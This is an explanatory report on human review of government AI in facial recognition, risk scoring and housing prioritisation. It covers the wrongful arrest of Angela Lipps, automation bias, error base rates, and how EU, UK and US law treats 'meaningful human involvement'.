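# Human Review of Government AI in Surveillance, Housing and Criminal Justice: Accuracy, Fairness and Public Trust

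## What human review of government AI means and where it is used

Human review of government AI, also called keeping a "human in the loop," means that a person considers an AI system's output in an individual case before a public agency acts on it. Police use AI to compare a photograph with millions of stored faces, and to raise an alarm when a camera picks up something shaped like a gun. Courts use it to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing. Housing agencies use it to rank applicants when there are far more of them than homes. The agencies usually promise that the software only advises and that an official decides. This reviewer may be a face analyst, a police officer, a judge or a housing worker. How much the review protects people depends on how likely the reviewer is to notice when the software is wrong.

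### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, someone committed a string of bank frauds in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Surveillance cameras filmed a woman using a fake US Army ID to withdraw money. Police in neighboring West Fargo, who had a similar case, ran the photo from a fake ID through Clearview AI, a commercial service that compares faces with billions of pictures from the internet. West Fargo police told CNN's Zoe Sottile that the service "identified a potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps" (*Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*). Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, lived more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota.

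The software played no further part after West Fargo sent the result to Fargo. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026) reports that a Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driver's license photo. PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that the detective then wrote in court documents that she appeared to match the suspect's facial features, body type and hairstyle. The local prosecutor's office reviewed the file, and a judge signed a warrant on July 1. The Fargo police had not contacted Lipps before officers in Tennessee arrested her on July 14.

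So several people were involved between the software's output and the arrest. West Fargo police had the same match but charged nobody because their detectives did not have enough evidence, they told MPR News (*Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). West Fargo had searched with the picture on the fake ID, but Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed it had also used the surveillance photos. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later pointed out that a person who uses a fake ID may not be the person in its photo. Even a perfect match would therefore have identified only the person pictured on the ID, who was not necessarily the person at the bank counter.

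The detective's comparison could do little to fix this. Software that searches billions of faces for a resemblance is likely to find one, so a human who confirms the resemblance adds little. Evidence from outside the search, such as where Lipps was on the days of the frauds, would have added more. Her court-appointed lawyer found that evidence in her bank records, which placed her in Tennessee. Detectives first interviewed her on December 19, five months after the arrest, according to the police department's timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026). The prosecutor, the judge and the detective agreed to drop the charges on December 23, and the jail released her the next day.

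Lipps's $10 million lawsuit alleges that she lost her home, her car and other property, according to ABC News's *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). The match may not account for all of her time in jail because, according to her complaint, Tennessee held her for several months while it resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reports that Fargo denies her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the suit.

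### Three kinds of output

Clearview's output was an identification, a claim that this face may belong to that person. An alert is a similar claim, for example that a license plate is on the stolen list or that an object is a gun. Such claims are true or false when the system makes them, so a reviewer can in principle check them. After a crime, the system usually produces a candidate list, which ranks similar faces. The reviewer has to decide whether any of them is the right person and then, separately, whether there is enough other evidence to act. Zibolski made this distinction only afterwards: "It's not an identification, it's a potential suspect," he said in WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*. With a live alert, the reviewer may have only seconds. Sottile recounts that in 2025 armed police in Baltimore County handcuffed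 and searched a high school student after a security system flagged his empty bag of Doritos as a possible firearm. A wrong identification or alert can lead to an innocent person being searched at gunpoint or jailed for months, and a missed one can leave a dangerous person at large.

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do something in the future, such as miss court or commit another crime. "High risk" might mean that 30 out of 100 people with similar records failed to appear (an invented figure). A judge can't check that rate against a single defendant, who will either appear or not. The judge decides whether to respond to the probability with release, release with conditions, or jail. If the score is too high, someone who would have come back to court loses their liberty, and perhaps a job. A score that is too low may lead to the release of someone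 who goes on to harm another person. Landlords and housing agencies use similar scores to screen tenants.

A priority score ranks people for something scarce, usually by estimated need or vulnerability. It is partly a measurement and partly a policy, because someone had to decide, for example, whether a chronic illness should count for more than a year on the street. The housing worker who reviews the score has to judge whether it reflects the applicant's real situation and whether to move that person up or down. If there are 20 homes and 200 applicants, moving one person up to place 20 pushes another down to place 21, who then gets no home. Mistakes are unusually hard to see because the person who loses the home is not present at the review and may never learn that anyone made a choice.

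### Degrees of human involvement

"Human oversight" can describe very different jobs. In human review proper, an official must approve each decision before it takes effect. In a looser arrangement, which engineers often call "human on the loop," the system runs by itself while an operator watches and can step in. For example, a camera system might send out traffic fines automatically unless a clerk stops them. A manager may instead supervise the system's overall performance, reviewing error rates and complaints every month and deciding whether to keep using it. A manager can spot patterns that no single case reveals, but usually too late to help the people already affected.

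Fargo's new rules combine two of these jobs. According to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), a unit commander must now approve each case before detectives request a facial recognition search. The head of investigations also receives all facial recognition identifications once a month. Zibolski also exercised supervision when he decided to stop using West Fargo's system, explaining, "We don't know how it's run or how it's overseen."

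A solely automated decision is one that an agency makes without meaningful human involvement and that has legal or similarly serious effects. Automatic traffic fines may well count as solely automated even when a clerk monitors the system, because nobody looks at any particular driver's case. An official's signature on every decision does not show meaningful involvement either if the official signs 200 an hour. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the result, and there are separate legal tests for this.

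Information is the easiest of these to withhold from a reviewer. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) says that police in Maryland relied on a false match to arrest Ms. Williams, who then spent six months in jail, and that they concealed the match from the court when they applied for the warrant. A judge can refuse a warrant but cannot question a search that police have not disclosed. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists her case as the fourteenth known of its kind in the United States.

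### Terms for errors and corrections

An example with invented numbers introduces most of the terms. A camera scans 100,000 people in a station, 10 of whom are wanted by the police. The system flags 9 of those 10 and one in every thousand of the others, about 100 people.

Those 100 are false positives, or wrong alerts. The wanted person the system missed is a false negative. The base rate is how common the thing sought is among all the cases the system examines, here 10 in 100,000. It strongly affects the share of alerts that are right. The system is wrong about only one innocent person in a thousand, yet only 9 of its 109 alerts, about 8 percent, are right. If 1,000 of the 100,000 people were wanted, about 90 percent of the same system's alerts would be right.

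An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's output. Suppose an officer dismisses 60 of the 109 alerts, an override rate of 55 percent. If 58 of the 60 people flagged in those alerts were innocent and 2 were wanted, the officer has spared 58 people a stop and let 2 suspects go, and 7 of the remaining 49 alerts are correct. An officer who dismissed 60 alerts at random would have the same override rate but would let about 5 suspects go. A manager can therefore learn very little about the quality of the review from the override rate alone.

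Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, as when an officer stops a man who is visibly far too tall to be the person the system identified. Britain's police inspectorate reported something close to it in November 2026. Inspectors found that in a small number of cases "officers relied too heavily" on facial recognition results, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of coverage in the Guardian. The inspectors also met investigators who did not know that a match is intelligence and not evidence. Training might correct that separate problem, but automation bias can affect even people who know the rule, largely because of how agencies set up the job.

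The problem of selective labels is that outcomes are visible only for some decisions. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 12 of them miss court. Nobody knows how many of the 40 in jail would have missed it, because a detained person cannot miss court, so those 40 decisions cannot be directly marked right or wrong. The same problem arises at the station, where the 2 suspects the officer waved through will probably never be recorded as mistakes.

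### Accuracy, fairness and public trust

Agencies and the public expect human review to make decisions more accurate, keep errors from falling unfairly on some groups, and give people reason to trust the agency. Review can achieve one of these goals without achieving the others.

Take accuracy and fairness, again with invented numbers. A system produces 200 false matches, 100 in each of two neighborhoods of equal size. Reviewers catch 80 in the first neighborhood and 40 in the second. False matches have fallen from 200 to 80, a large gain in accuracy, but 60 of the remaining 80 now fall on the second neighborhood, which used to bear half. Reviewers can produce this result without meaning to, through selective adherence: they follow an output more readily when it agrees with what they already believe, stereotypes included. Even-handedness is no guarantee in the other direction. A reviewer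 who dismissed alerts by tossing a coin would treat both neighborhoods alike, and would throw out correct alerts as readily as false ones. And if the system itself is skewed, an equally careful look at every case can pass the skew along. The British inspectors reported that the police algorithm is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities; reviewers who caught half the errors in every group would leave the proportions exactly as they were. (There are also competing definitions of fairness, which cannot always be met together.)

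People may trust an agency, meaning they are willing to rely on it, even when its process is inaccurate or unfair. Trustworthiness is whether the agency deserves that trust. On March 17, 2026, Prairie Public reported Zibolski's assurance that Fargo's process had "a number of checks and balances," along with his complaint that incomplete news coverage was damaging public trust. A week later, he announced that his department had made mistakes and apologized for their effect on community trust. Anyone who believed him during that week was trusting a process that had already failed.

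The public can also be wary of an agency that uses AI carefully. *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the campaign organization Open Rights Group (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), cites a British survey in which 72 percent of people said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. The paper also reports that most people are uncomfortable with the use of AI in decisions that affect their lives. These views concern AI in general, so one agency's good record may do little to change them.

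### How widely agencies use AI

The most detailed official count cited here comes from the United States, where federal agencies report their AI uses every year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), which puts the growth since 2024 at 105 percent. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 percent. They differ because Government Executive starts from a 2024 total of 1,757 and Brookings, judging by the percentages, from about 2,130. Neither figure cleanly measures growth in use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 mostly because it changed what it reported, its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Of the uses for which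 agencies gave a stage of deployment, nearly 60 percent were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

Law enforcement agencies account for a large share of these uses. Brookings counts 170 at the Department of Justice, 54 percent of the department's list, and 86 at the Department of Homeland Security, 36 percent of its list. MeriTalk counts 30 Homeland Security uses that involve facial recognition. The department also lists Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration and border agents use to compare faces and fingerprints with agency records. FedScoop reports that agents have used it since May 2025.

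The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and the Justice Department says it withheld some information. A bigger gap for policing, courts and housing is that the inventory covers only federal agencies, while city police, county courts and local housing agencies handle most cases. It would not include West Fargo's use of Clearview, a system that Zibolski said even the leadership of the neighboring police force had not known about. In Britain, Mackenzie-Gray Scott reports more than 1,500 public-sector AI contracts worth £3.35 billion, but these figures measure purchases and don't show how many of the systems affect individual cases.

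OMB's inventory also marks 445 uses as "high-impact," nearly half of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. According to the National Law Review, the label applies when an AI output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety, and the agency must then test the system, provide human oversight and offer appeals. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

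An agency can avoid the high-risk label by arguing that an official makes the final decision, so the AI's output is only one input and not the "principal basis". Between 2024 and 2025, 32 uses lost the label, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that high-impact systems often work by informing a human, which makes the test very hard to apply. The Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* sets a stricter standard for hiring, under which human oversight alone does not exempt a use. The official has to review the supporting data independently and evaluate the logic, so that the decision has its own justification.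 A detective who only confirms that two faces look alike would not meet that standard.

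## What the law requires of a human reviewer

The federal hiring standard is stricter than most of the law on human review. Few laws make an official justify a decision independently of the software, and some stop applying once a person is properly involved. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, describes two legal roles for human review. It helps determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated," and data protection law can require it as a compliance step. An agency therefore has to ask whether its decision is solely automated, whether its system belongs to a regulated class, who must review the output, and what to record. It can test its answers on a hard case, in which a well-trained official has full power to reject any output but approves every one after ten seconds.

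### Is the decision solely automated?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right works as a ban, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes. A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police and prosecutors. Its Article 11 requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects or significantly affect someone, unless a law authorizes them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention.

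Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes advice from EU authorities and from the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that reviewers must check a recommendation and must not routinely apply it. On that reading, an agency does not escape either rule just by putting a person at the end of the process. If the official spends only ten seconds on a case, the agency is still making solely automated decisions.

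The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, extended the rule in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. The company withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges worried that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty to.

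A city that buys a priority score from a vendor could face the same argument if its housing workers nearly always follow the score. It isn't clear how far the argument extends, because the case concerned private lending and the court set no threshold for "strongly." If officials agree with a score in a hypothetical 95 percent of cases, they may be relying on it, or the score may usually be right. The ten-second official is easier to classify, because nothing suggests any other basis for the decisions.

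The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, advises agencies to presume that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of police in Durham, England, who frequently followed a tool's predictions of who would reoffend. The EDPS says this is practical advice and not an interpretation of the law.

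Britain inherited Article 22 but has replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful," but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can specify what counts as meaningful through regulations that Parliament approves, so a future government could include some kinds of quick check.

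The fullest guide for now is the ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where "ADM" means automated decision-making. Under the draft, a reviewer should assess the case while the outcome can still change, be able to influence it, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. These criteria apply to each decision, so if an agency only makes spot checks, the decisions it doesn't check are solely automated. The official who spends ten seconds on a case has the authority and training but probably doesn't take the relevant data into account. Time alone doesn't determine whether a review is adequate, though, because ten seconds may be enough to see that a camera has misread a license plate but is far too little to read a housing application.

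The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example from recruitment in which a manager receives job candidates marked red, amber or green, concentrates on the green ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has "rubber-stamped" the red rejections, so they are solely automated even though a person clicked the button. A green candidate in the same competition may still have had a real review. The same reasoning would apply to a housing worker who reads the top 30 of 200 files and lets the software turn down the rest, since the ICO treats a refusal of housing support as a legal effect.

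EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the British rules leave a "massive loophole" for people who act solely on a system's conclusion. The rubber-stamp test closes that loophole in principle, but an agency is the first to judge whether its own reviewers pass. Most employers in the ICO's study thought they had meaningful human involvement, but the evidence indicated that they did not.

The guidance is also not final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. Courts will have to take the finished code into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). In mid-November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

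Failing the British test has milder consequences than failing the European one. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO's description of the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards." The agency may keep its ten-second review if it informs people about the decisions and lets them comment, contest the result and have a human intervene. The rules are much stricter for sensitive data such as health records, which a housing score may well include. A solely automated decision then needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in law or contract.

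British police follow a parallel version of these rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018*. It has been fully in force since February 5, 2026, and the ICO's draft does not cover it. It applies only to decisions with adverse effects, and an arrest would surely count as one. Police may withhold the safeguards where necessary, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as they reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect may know nothing about the decision in such cases, which leaves the reviewer as the main protection. The intelligence services have a far looser test, under which a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An official with that opportunity would satisfy the test even if they spent only ten seconds on the case or never opened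 the file.

### Is the system in a regulated class?

The EU's AI Act imposes duties based on what a system is used for, and adding a human reviewer does not remove them. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification (recognizing people at a distance, usually by their faces), police assessments of the risk that someone will offend, and decisions about eligibility for essential public benefits, which include housing assistance according to the preamble. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work, unless the system profiles people, as most risk and priority scores do.

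Most of the duties that come with the high-risk label do not apply yet. They would have started on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses. Its preamble attributes the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new date applies to Article 14, on human oversight, and Article 26, on the organizations that use the systems.

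A vendor that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The Act as first adopted set a final compliance date of August 2, 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. A police force that buys facial recognition in 2028 could therefore get a system that the vendor has not yet had to design for human oversight.

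A weakened duty to train staff now applies. Since July 2026, agencies have had to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The ban on predicting crime from profiling alone is also in force. It has applied since February 2, 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce it since that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reported no announced enforcement of any of the Act's prohibitions. The forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the ban's conditions. Nobody may sell or use an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on personality traits. The ban does not cover software that forecasts burglaries by neighborhood without profiling individuals. It also does not cover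 software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity."

If a program ranks residents as likely burglars from their age, debts and address, an official who reviews only that profile cannot make the program lawful, whether the review takes ten seconds or is slow and conscientious, because it adds no facts about any burglary. This makes the boundary stricter than the GDPR's, where careful thought about the output may be enough. If detectives already had a suspect's fingerprints from the scene, they could use software to help assess his involvement, and the system would count as high-risk rather than prohibited. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an agency arguing that an assessment did not rest solely on profiling must show that the further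 element was real, substantial and meaningful.

Britain has no comparable list. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, no statute deals specifically with police facial recognition. Forces rely on common law, general legislation, codes and their own policies, within limits the Court of Appeal set in its 2020 Bridges judgment. A government consultation on a new legal framework ended in February 2026.

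The US category of "high-impact" AI uses comes from M-25-21, a memorandum OMB issued in April 2025. It gave federal agencies until April 3, 2026 to apply minimum practices to these uses or stop them. The practices include testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight and appeals. An agency's chief AI officer can waive them. The gaps Brookings found in the 2025 inventory suggest many agencies had a lot left to do. But a blank field does not prove that a safeguard is missing, and the inventory cannot show how many uses agencies fixed, waived or shut down by the deadline.

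The memorandum should cover a use of AI in which an official spends ten seconds on each output and approves every one, because the output is then clearly the "principal basis" for the decisions. But each agency decides for itself whether its uses meet that definition.

### Who must review?

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, agencies will have to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support." The Commission's text of *Article 14* mostly binds the companies that build the systems. They must enable reviewers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system.

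Neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires an agency to show that its reviewers ever use these powers. A trained and authorized official who spends ten seconds on each case might satisfy most of the wording. The best argument against the agency is probably that "necessary support" includes enough time to do the work. The scholar Ben Green has criticized oversight policies more generally for assuming that people can do the oversight required of them.

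An additional rule for remote biometric identification bars anyone from acting on an identification until at least two people with the right competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One of them can be the person operating the system, and automatic log entries may be a sufficient record of their checks, according to the preamble as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Two officials who spent ten seconds each would produce the right log entries, but such a brief check is hardly verification. Even two careful people comparing the same pair of faces may confirm only that the faces look alike, which was the weakness of the detective's comparison in Fargo.

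The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Agencies in these areas are among the most likely to search for a face, so this exception could exempt many of the searches the rule would otherwise cover.

Another provision in Article 26, which has no such exception, bars police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of a retrospective biometric search. Police also need approval from a court or similar authority within 48 hours when they search for a particular suspect, but not when they make an initial identification from facts directly linked to the offense. Fargo's case looks like an initial identification. Under these rules, the lawfulness of Angela Lipps's arrest would probably have depended on whether one detective's look at her photos counted as more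 than the software's output. Article 26 sets no standard for how much more police need.

In Britain, the ICO distinguishes human involvement before a decision from human intervention, which a person can request after a solely automated decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) recommends that the later reviewer have all the original data and consider any new evidence from the person affected. The agency must respond within a month, or three months in complex cases. EU guidance quoted by the ICO also requires the reviewer to have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision." A ten-second check is a greater risk to the agency at this stage, because it means the agency has failed to provide one of the safeguards, whereas a token check before the decision only means that the safeguards apply.

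American state laws tend to require a human decision-maker without specifying how that person should decide. Virginia's 2025 law requires one for decisions about pretrial release, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole, and lets defendants challenge an AI tool's recommendation. It sets no standard for the quality of the human's involvement, so an official who spends ten seconds on a decision probably complies. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) notes that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are also building rules for public-sector AI that include human review. Spatola warns that such review can become "procedural theater" if agencies introduce AI to save time and then measure officials by their speed.

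### What must be recorded?

From December 2027, agencies in the EU will have to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Police will have to document every retrospective biometric search in the case file and report each year on their use of these systems. Article 12 of the AI Act also requires the logs of a remote biometric identification system to identify the people who verified a match. Such a log would prove that the official who spent ten seconds on a match approved it, but it would not necessarily show what the official looked at or for how long. An agency that wants to prove meaningful review will therefore need to record more than the Act requires.

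The ICO's draft comes closer to this. Under it, agencies should record how the human took part in each decision and use systems that can produce an audit trail of the main points that determined the decision. They should also track how often later reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may mean that the system has a problem. The ICO uses "should" for good practice and "must" for legal duties, so a missing record does not by itself break the law. But without a record, the agency has little evidence against a claim that the review was a rubber stamp, though an accurate record of a ten-second review would be even worse for it.

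In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required judges who see a defendant's score from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Eric Loomis had appealed a six-year prison sentence from a judge who had seen his COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk of reoffending. He argued that he could not check the scores because the company kept its method secret. The court upheld the sentence but barred Wisconsin judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing a score to carry written warnings that, among other things, the method is secret, the score rests on data about groups, and some studies question whether it overrates the risk of minority defendants.

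A judge who adopted the score in ten seconds would violate these conditions, but could appear to meet them by adding a few lines to the record about the seriousness of the crime. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this although nobody could check it.

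## Checking a facial recognition match before an arrest

Several officials usually handle a face match before anyone makes an arrest, so police have more chances to check it than the judge had to check Eric Loomis's risk score. In a search of stored photographs, which British police call retrospective facial recognition, officers compare a picture of an unknown person with a database of known people.

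Police run these searches routinely. Britain's Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, reports that the police inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 31, 2026. About 74 percent of them returned at least one possible match. That figure includes any search that returned only the wrong people, so it isn't a success rate.

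NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), a policy that a local surveillance law requires New York City's police department to publish, describes the steps in unusual detail. A detective submits one or more images with a case number. A trained facial recognition analyst chooses an image, runs the search and compares the resulting faces with it one by one. Other analysts review the chosen candidate, and a supervisor gives final approval. The detective then receives a report with a warning that the match is not probable cause, the level of suspicion American police need for an arrest. The detective has to find other evidence first. At least four people should therefore see a match before an arrest, but all of them can miss a mistake.

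### Choosing the image

Facial recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers and looks for stored faces whose numbers are close. In a blurred picture, the numbers depend partly on the blur. Some stored faces will still be closer than others, so unless someone has set a minimum score, the search returns a list of possible matches that looks normal. British inspectors found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny.

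A search with a poor picture may also find nothing useful, which is the safer failure if the police accept it. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), a report by Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law reposted by the AI Incident Database, describes a case from April 2017 in which a camera in a New York pharmacy filmed a man apparently stealing beer. His face was partly hidden and heavily pixelated, and the search found no useful matches. A detective in the NYPD's face unit thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the police searched with a photo of Harrelson instead. Garvie waited more than two years to obtain the 3,700 pages of police records behind the report through a lawsuit, according to FOX 5 NY's *NYPD defends how it uses facial-recognition tech*.

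Once police entered Harrelson's photo, the software searched for people who resembled Harrelson. The only link to the man in the pharmacy was one detective's impression of a resemblance, and careful review of the results could not make that link any stronger. The NYPD's current rules would not allow this search. The picture must show the unidentified person, and staff may only crop it, rotate it or correct its brightness.

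A sharp picture can also be the wrong one, as the photo on the fake ID in Fargo may have been. A later reviewer can catch either mistake only if the case file contains the exact picture used in the search and a note of where it came from. The NYPD's report to the detective includes the picture.

### Running the search

The person in the picture may not be in the database. In that case, every face on the candidate list belongs to someone else, but the list looks much like one that includes the right person.

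Consider an invented example in which an analyst handles 100 searches and the right person is in the database in 40 of them. The analyst finds that person 80 percent of the time, and in the other 60 searches picks a lookalike 30 percent of the time. Detectives get 32 correct leads and 18 false ones. If the police also start searching in less promising cases, so that the right person is in the database in only 20 of every 100 searches, the same analyst, working just as carefully, produces 16 correct leads and 24 false ones.

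In 2025 the inspectorate urged British police forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition and to check images against the available databases before closing any investigation (Biometric Update, *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, 2025). More searches will probably solve more crimes. But if the extra images are of lower quality, or the people in them are less likely to be in the databases, a larger share of the leads will be false.

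Searching a larger photo collection returns the right person more often, but it also returns more lookalikes. The NYPD's own collection contains only arrest and parole photos, and searching outside it requires approval from three of the department's most senior officials in each case. According to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*, police nonetheless identified Zuhdi Ahmed, a 21-year-old student, through photos of his high school formal, a school play and his graduation. Legal Aid Society (2025), New York's largest group of public defenders, says the city's fire department acted as a proxy for the police by using Clearview AI and driver's license photos to run a search the police could not have run themselves.

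A judge dismissed the charge against Ahmed. In the ruling, quoted in the Legal Aid Society's letter to the inspector general, the judge warned that where the state gathers so much information, "transparency must remain a touchstone, lest fairness be lost." The process failed whether or not the match was correct. When another agency runs a search, the NYPD's analysts and their supervisor need not review it.

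Legal Aid Society also says that a unit in the NYPD's Intelligence Division has produced matches after the department's official face unit found none, and that this unit documented its searches poorly. A failed search suggests that the person isn't on file or that the picture is too poor to use. If a second unit can search elsewhere until it gets a name, and the file records only the successful search, everyone who later reviews the match will think it is stronger than it is.

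### Comparing the faces

People tend to overrate their skill at matching faces because they are so good at recognizing the faces they know. Most can recognize a friend in a bad photo because they have seen that face for years in different lights and moods. With a stranger they have only the two pictures, and a change of camera, age or expression can make the same person look like someone else. The software's candidate list makes this even harder. Two random strangers usually differ in some obvious way, but the software has already discarded the faces that do.

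In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, David White and colleagues (2015) measured how often people make mistakes when they review possible matches from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants saw a photo and a list of eight faces that the software had selected from a large database of passport pictures, and had to decide whether the same person was on the list. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60 percent of those for children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

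So an analyst's years in the job are weak evidence of skill, plausibly because officers seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong. These were also passport photos, which are front-facing and evenly lit, while a frame from a shop's security camera is usually much worse.

*Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues, 2018) tested how well specialists do in good conditions. Forensic facial examiners had up to three months and their usual tools to judge 20 difficult pairs of photos. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale from certainly the same person to certainly different people. Each participant's score was the chance that they rated a random same-person pair as more likely to show the same person than a random different-person pair, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect accuracy 1. The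 median examiner scored 0.93 and the median student 0.68. The best of four algorithms, which dated from 2017, scored 0.96. Combining one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's gave a median score of 1.0, higher than combining two examiners' ratings.

This is probably the best experimental evidence for keeping a human in the process, but the test was small and its conditions were unlike those of a police search. The examiner and the algorithm judged every pair separately, and the researchers merged their ratings afterwards. A police analyst sees only the faces that the algorithm has already chosen, so the analyst's errors are no longer independent of the algorithm's. The combination did so well in the test because the errors were independent.

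In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, John Howard and colleagues (2020) tested how knowing someone else's answer affects people's judgments of faces. More than 300 volunteers rated the similarity of pairs of faces. Some first saw a label stating that a computer or another person had judged the faces to be the same or different. The labels shifted ratings by a full step on the scale. Volunteers who saw them could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as the others could, but they required less similarity to call a pair a match when it was labeled "same" and more when it was labeled "different." Computer and human labels had the same effect, although the volunteers trusted human identifications less.

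If the same bias occurs in police work, telling analysts to look harder won't remove it, because these volunteers were already looking. Having analysts write down their own judgment before they see anyone else's might help more.

In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2023), Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock gave people the decisions of a simulated system that was more than 90 percent accurate. People matched faces better with this help than without it, but in all five experiments they did worse than the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that most people find easy, and they overruled many of its correct decisions. An agency that adds a human checker to a very accurate system may therefore lose some accuracy at this step. Somebody still has to look at the rest of the case, because the system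 compares only faces, but these results suggest that a person contributes least when comparing the two pictures.

Many programs also show a score beside each candidate. In a later simulation, psychologists asked mock examiners to compare a culprit's face with three candidates, which were randomly assigned high, medium and low confidence scores. The examiners tended to think the face with the high score looked most like the culprit. A score usually measures only how close the two lists of numbers are, though a score of 95 is easy to misread as a 95 percent chance that the candidate is the right person. That chance also depends on the quality of the picture, the size of the database and whether the culprit is in it.

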